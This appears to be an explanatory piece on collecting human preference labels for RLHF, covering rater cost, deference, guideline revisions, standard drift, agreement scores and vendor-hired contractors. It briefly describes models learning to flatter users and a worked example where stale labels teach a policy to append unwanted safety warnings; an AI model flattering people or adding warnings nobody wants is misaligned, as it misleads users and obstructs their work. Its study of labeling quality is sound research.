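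Online DPO needs many judgments. Guo and colleagues saw the policy's behavior change only after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs, which is four times the number of comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 dataset.

A team may also need several people to judge each comparison. Wang and colleagues required three to five judgments per pair. At that rate, 20,000 comparisons would take 60,000 to 100,000 judgments, or 2,000 to 3,300 hours of work at two minutes each.

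Simulated raters also make different mistakes from human raters. In the DeepMind experiment, if the simulator gave one answer a 70% chance of winning, it picked the other answer 30% of the time. This can resemble disagreement between two careful people, but it doesn't reproduce the errors people make when they get tired, misread an instruction or change their standard between batches. The same simulator also judged the finished policies, so its preferences were correct by definition. With raters like OpenAI's in 2019, who preferred copied summaries, a more efficient algorithm would only have learned that preference from fewer labels.

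Some theoretical work allows raters to differ in skill. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) combines old comparisons from raters of varying competence with new feedback, and estimates how reliable each rater is. This improved learning in a simple mathematical setting, but that setting doesn't include researchers correcting raters.

AI judges also remove most of the difficulty of explaining a standard. When Guo and colleagues told PaLM 2-L to prefer answers that were "helpful and very short", the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to 40. Human raters scored the shorter answers 3.26 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for the original ones. The researchers changed the standard by rewriting a prompt, whereas with human raters they would have had to revise the guidelines, check that people understood them the same way, and collect new labels. The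 experiments with AI judges leave out this work, so they can't show whether close contact with raters is worth the effort.

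## When does close contact with raters distort the data?

Close contact can make raters agree more without making them better judges. A rater may copy a confident colleague's choice, and if the researchers' standard is poor, they pass it on to everyone they train. Conversations with raters also lead researchers to revise their rules, which leaves earlier labels out of date.

### Agreement after discussion

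In OpenAI's 2020 project, researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, compared with 65% to 80% of those they judged alone. Some of that increase probably came from better understanding. But agreement also rises when a junior colleague gives in to a senior one, and the 95% figure alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

Deference makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If five raters ask about a comparison in a chat room and all adopt the first answer, the researchers have one judgment instead of five. The simplest protection is to record everyone's choice before any discussion and calculate agreement only from those choices. The answer reached in discussion can still go into training, since it may well be better.

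To find out whether a discussion taught people anything, researchers can hide old comparisons among new ones and see whether the agreement lasts. Here are some invented results for two groups:

| Comparisons, and how people judge them | Agreement in a group that came to share a standard | Agreement in a group where some people gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet discussed, judged alone | 70% | 70% |
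| Just discussed | 95% | 95% |
| Discussed a month ago, judged again alone | 88% | 73% |
| Never discussed but posing the same kind of choice, judged alone | 85% | 70% |

Comparisons that raters have never discussed are the better test, because raters can't answer them by remembering what the group decided. The hidden questions also have to look like the current ones. In OpenAI's 2019 project the test questions didn't, so raters could have learned to recognize them.

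Researchers should also repeat some comparisons that nobody discussed, because raters change some of their choices even without a discussion. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had two annotators each label 80 items a second time without telling them the items were repeats. One kept the original label on 61 items and the other on 67. So a rater who reverses a fifth of their choices after a discussion may not have deferred to anyone.

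Even agreement on new comparisons can mislead if raters have learned to predict the researchers' choices without finding the reasons convincing. To check for this, researchers can give the written reasons, but not the group's answers, to raters who weren't part of the discussion and see whether they make the same choices. If they do, the written reasons are enough to guide raters who haven't talked with the researchers. Otherwise, the guidelines may be incomplete, or the group may have agreed mainly to please the researchers. Interviews with the outside raters could help show which.

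*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) describes a similar test for a different task, deciding how one policy document changes another. The annotators had disagreed systematically about which pairs of documents were related at all, so the researchers wrote a training guide and collected 90 practice pairs, each with both annotators' original labels, the correct label and a written explanation. They measured agreement on 30 other pairs before and after the training, without showing anyone the answers. With 30 pairs, an agreement rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only a large improvement would be clear.

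Raters can also learn through close contact what the researchers hope to find. In the study of research papers, the annotators labeled a second batch after the researchers had analyzed the first, so the analysis could have influenced their labels. To check, the researchers recalculated their results separately for each batch. For one annotator, the main results appeared in the first batch, but one smaller pattern appeared only in the second. Teams that collect preferences in batches could run the same check whenever they have shown raters results from an earlier batch.

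### Old labels under new rules

Suppose a team has 40,000 comparisons, and in 20% of them only one answer ends with a safety warning. The guidelines told raters to choose that answer. The researchers then decide the warnings are annoying and reverse the rule. They collect 10,000 new comparisons, and in 20% of these, again, only one answer ends with a warning.

The reward model is now trained on 8,000 judgments in favor of warnings and 2,000 against. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the best fit gives an answer with a warning an extra score of log(8,000/2,000), or about 1.4, which predicts that raters will choose it 80% of the time. The policy then learns to add warnings, although every rater now working on the project would reject them.

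An ordinary accuracy test would hide the mistake. If the team sets aside a random sample of all 50,000 labels for testing, a reward model that always prefers warnings will match 80% of the affected labels, while one that follows the new rule will match 20%. The team could easily pick the wrong model because it scored better.

The table shows what the team could do, at two minutes per comparison.

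| Choice | Judgments under the old rule | Judgments under the new rule | Extra rating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 8,000 | 2,000 | None |
| Collect 30,000 more new comparisons | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Drop the affected old labels | 0 | 2,000 | None |
| Relabel the affected old comparisons | 0 | 10,000 | About 270 hours |

Collecting more data is the most expensive choice and only produces a tie. Dropping the old labels is free and may be enough if the rule is simple. Relabeling keeps more examples, which is useful if the rule is subtle.

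Both solutions depend on knowing which labels are affected. If every label has a guideline version, the team knows that the problem lies somewhere in the first 40,000, but rechecking all of them would take more than 1,300 hours. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes also recording which guidelines apply to each example, partly to limit relabeling when the guidelines change. In this example, the team could use that record to find the 8,000 comparisons.

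Researchers in other fields already revise old labels. For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of results from clinical trials, annotators refined their guidelines on batches of 10, 30 and 92 abstracts to produce version 1. They later made three changes for version 2, including a rule on when to mark the words "from baseline", and revised the labels on 500 abstracts to match. In *PrionNER* (2026), which labels terms in papers about prion disease, annotators at first did not mark "brain" as a part of the body or "death" as a complication, but later did. The researchers then applied the final rules to the whole dataset.

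Preference labels are harder to repair when a rule changes. A computer can find every "brain" in a set of papers, but a comparison usually depends on several considerations. A new rule about politeness, for example, changes the answer only when the two outputs are otherwise close, so automatically reversing the old choices would introduce new mistakes. It would help if raters briefly noted the main reason for each choice, which takes only a few seconds.

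*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes using numbered versions for records of how professionals use AI and noting which earlier category each new category came from. If a category splits in two, analysts can still count old and new records together under the original name. This works when a rule becomes more detailed but not when it is reversed, because the old and new labels then contradict each other.

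Rules are easier to change early in a project. According to *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), annotation projects traditionally refine their guidelines in a pilot phase, when several people label the same documents and discuss the results. Anyone who joins later first labels documents with known answers. If agreement is too low, the project retrains them or, preferably, improves the guidelines. That preference makes sense during a pilot, but after 40,000 labels, every improvement leaves those labels based on the old rules. Rule changes are easier to manage with batched collection than with continuous collection, because a team can limit them to the breaks between batches and use the batch number to identify the version of the guidelines.

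### When standards drift

Standards can also change when the guidelines stay the same. Raters get more experienced, see better outputs, and leave or join the project.

Ziegler and colleagues saw raters' scoring standards shift when they used 1-to-10 scores in 2019. If a rater uses 7 to mean "better than most of what I see", a summary that earns a 7 in the first week may earn only a 5 once the policy has improved. The average score could then stay flat while the summaries get better. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater sees both outputs at once, but they don't prevent the rater's priorities from changing, for example through a growing dislike of long answers.

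In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues looked for changes in their raters' standards. In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from the supervised baseline and human-written summaries, and measured how often raters preferred each. This rate would probably have moved if the raters' standards had changed, but it stayed constant within the noise.

The result is reassuring, but the check could have missed a lot. The training data for the third generation of reward models added only 438 such comparisons, and the fourth added 1,335 with the smaller baseline. With samples of this size, a change of less than about five percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The baseline in the training data also changed from one generation to the next, so the effects of a better baseline and stricter raters could have cancelled out. The average can also stay steady while individual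 raters drift in opposite directions. Since the check used no outputs from trained policies, it couldn't show whether raters had become more tolerant of patterns particular to those outputs.

A stricter check would put the same comparisons, including outputs from early and late policies, in every batch and give them to different raters each time, so that nobody remembers the answers. Researchers could then tell whether the raters as a group had changed. To see whether an individual had changed, they would need to show that person the same comparisons again after a long gap.

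*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) had one rater score how well AI-generated images represented a community, then score some of them again six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large differences count more than small ones. The researchers found nothing ambiguous about the images whose scores had changed. The rater had apparently become more sensitive to errors in representation, so the later scores may have been better. A repeat test can show that a rater's standard has changed, but someone still has to decide which scores to use.

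Drift can also be sudden. In the study of research papers, one annotator called 5.6% of recent examples "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. The 80 hidden repeats barely showed the change, because a rise of 4.4 points would alter only three or four labels out of 80. The overall rate in each batch was a more sensitive measure.

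The annotators saw the examples in random order, so a change in their standards affected every group of papers about equally. Teams that collect preferences can get the same protection by mixing outputs from old and new policies in each batch. If raters judge the old policy on Monday and the new one on Friday, and they are stricter on Friday, the new policy will look worse than it is.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work could systematically distort preference labels, and whether the distortion could carry over into the trained model. Such changes would be most harmful if many raters shared them, and close contact could cause that. For example, a researcher might complain in the chat room about wordy answers, and all the raters might become stricter that afternoon.

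### What agreement scores miss

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried to measure the quality of their raters' work and mostly gave up. The usual method is to score raters on shared questions with known answers, but they could not easily do this because each rater had a different conversation with the model.

The researchers asked raters to review each other's conversations instead. But raters who often discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two sophisticated answers. The models also kept changing, which made the choices harder to compare over time. The researchers then considered judging raters by how well they reviewed others, but those scores agreed poorly with the researchers' own spot checks of the same raters' conversations.

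Agreement scores can mislead when raters choose their own topics. Suppose two equally careful raters each agree with reviewers on 80% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If one chooses easy topics 80% of the time, that rater scores 76%. If the other chooses hard topics 80% of the time, that rater scores 64%. A rule that dismisses anyone below 70% would remove the second rater and leave the project with easier conversations. To compare raters fairly, researchers have to give them the same questions or adjust for difficulty.

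Raters can also reach high agreement too easily. When OpenAI used scores from 1 to 10 in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues worried that if most answers were a 7 or an 8, raters could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, such as always giving one of those scores.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that some of the answers raters give don't express a preference. In a dataset where people scored a model's replies on a 100-point scale, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater probably had no opinion about the greeting but had to enter a number. Comparisons may be more stable than these scores, but a rater who is forced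 to choose between two equally good outputs also has to record a preference they don't have.

Repeated questions can detect this kind of inconsistency, but not a consistent misunderstanding. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may still answer repeated questions consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, among other methods. Close contact can help here because a researcher who talks to both raters could quickly discover the difference.

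Removing inconsistent raters also changes the results. In the second dataset, less consistent raters scored requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that unreliable answers bias the data, but they leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. The link between consistency and harm ratings may arise partly because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

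### Whose standard should raters apply?

All these checks work only if there is a right standard for raters to learn. OpenAI's researchers set the standard for summaries themselves, which was reasonable because people mostly agree about what a good summary does. Stiennon and colleagues warned that the same approach would probably be wrong for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. They wrote that developers should then involve people from affected groups, both in defining good behavior and as raters.

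Their own raters were not representative of Reddit users or the public. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was 60 or older. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships, where age and culture could easily affect what seems important.

Anthropic largely let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But about 20 of them produced most of the data, so their views counted for far more than the other raters'.

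Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that researchers should decide in advance whether they want *descriptive* or *prescriptive* annotation. Descriptive annotation records what different people believe, so guidelines should leave room for disagreement, while prescriptive annotation applies one belief consistently, so guidelines should state that belief explicitly.

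They tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups and asking everyone whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful:

| What the group received | Agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
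| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last column corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often people used each answer. By that measure, 73.9% agreement is poor, because chance alone would produce about 67%. The short definition did no better than asking for personal feelings, so people given a brief instruction can still use their own standards while the researchers believe they have set a common one.

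Detailed written guidelines produced most of the agreement that a team might hope to get from close contact, but rules for hate speech are probably easier to write down than rules for choosing between two good answers. The 93.7% agreement shows only that people applied the guidelines the same way, and it would have been just as high if the guidelines had defined hate speech badly.

The same agreement score therefore means different things in the two kinds of project. When raters are meant to apply one standard, disagreement shows that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear. When they are meant to give their own views, disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to learn about, and correcting it would remove that information from the data. Röttger and colleagues say that agreement in such projects can at best measure how subjective the task is.

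OpenAI's 2020 project was clearly prescriptive. Anthropic's was closer to descriptive when it collected the choices, but it then trained a reward model that gives each answer a single score. A single score keeps what raters had in common but loses the reasons they differed. Röttger and colleagues say a project needs dozens or even hundreds of people per example to represent a range of beliefs about it. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison, which can't show whether other people would have disagreed.

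Outsiders can read written guidelines and object to them. Close contact can weaken this advantage if the real standard develops in unpublished chat messages and video calls. Researchers can reduce the problem by adding every ruling from these conversations to the guidelines, with a date and a reason.

Developers sometimes have good reason not to let raters judge by their own tastes. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating and critiquing ChatGPT's replies to real users. Internal documents show that the contractors are training the model to be less sycophantic. If people enjoy flattery, raters who chose the replies they liked would teach the model to flatter.

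### Raters hired through vendors

These remedies require researchers to know what raters are thinking, and raters to know what researchers want. Vendors can make both difficult. The contractors on Project Lily have Slack channels and written guides, and they summarize what they think the user is asking for before they rate the replies, which resembles a step in OpenAI's 2020 procedure. But other OpenAI projects can have more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). No research team could hold regular video calls with that many people.

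Some contractors review other contractors' work for signs of AI use. Their instructions forbid them to explain their suspicions, because people could then hide the signs more easily. The rule is sensible, but it means that an honest contractor who writes like a chatbot would not learn what looked suspicious. One contractor told Cox that people post examples in Slack and ask whether they are AI, and that the answer is usually yes. If reviewers ask before making up their own minds, their judgments can reflect deference to other raters, even when no researcher is present.

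科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes Katya, a worker at the training-data company Mercor. She joined several hundred people in a Slack channel who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Managers called the developer only "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Mercor next offered her work evaluating conversations between users and a chatbot. The offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Someone who doesn't know a model's purpose will find it hard to judge cases the criteria don't cover, or to notice that a criterion is wrong.

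Little is public about how often developers change their rules or how quickly the changes reach vendors' raters, partly because contractors are often not allowed to speak to the press. Problems in other kinds of labeling suggest what can go wrong. In interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a study of systems that detect things such as pedestrians, one participant said that instructions were "incomplete or altered" by the time they reached annotators. Another objected to guidelines 140 pages long. The study also lists having no way to ask questions as a cause of inconsistent labels. A rule change passed along this way may reach some raters late or not at all. Each label should therefore be stored with the version of the rules its rater had, because the date of a change doesn't reliably show which labels follow it.

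Raters also have to spend time learning each rule change. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure, inadequate training and unpaid training time among these workers' problems. If nobody pays raters to read a revised guide, many will skim it. Paying them to read it and then asking a few test questions on the new rule would cost much less than relabeling a batch.

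One contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Despite their other faults, agreement scores are good at catching this. On questions with a clear answer, random choices match careful ones about half the time, and deliberately bad choices match them much less often, so a few dozen questions answered by several raters would usually be enough to expose either.
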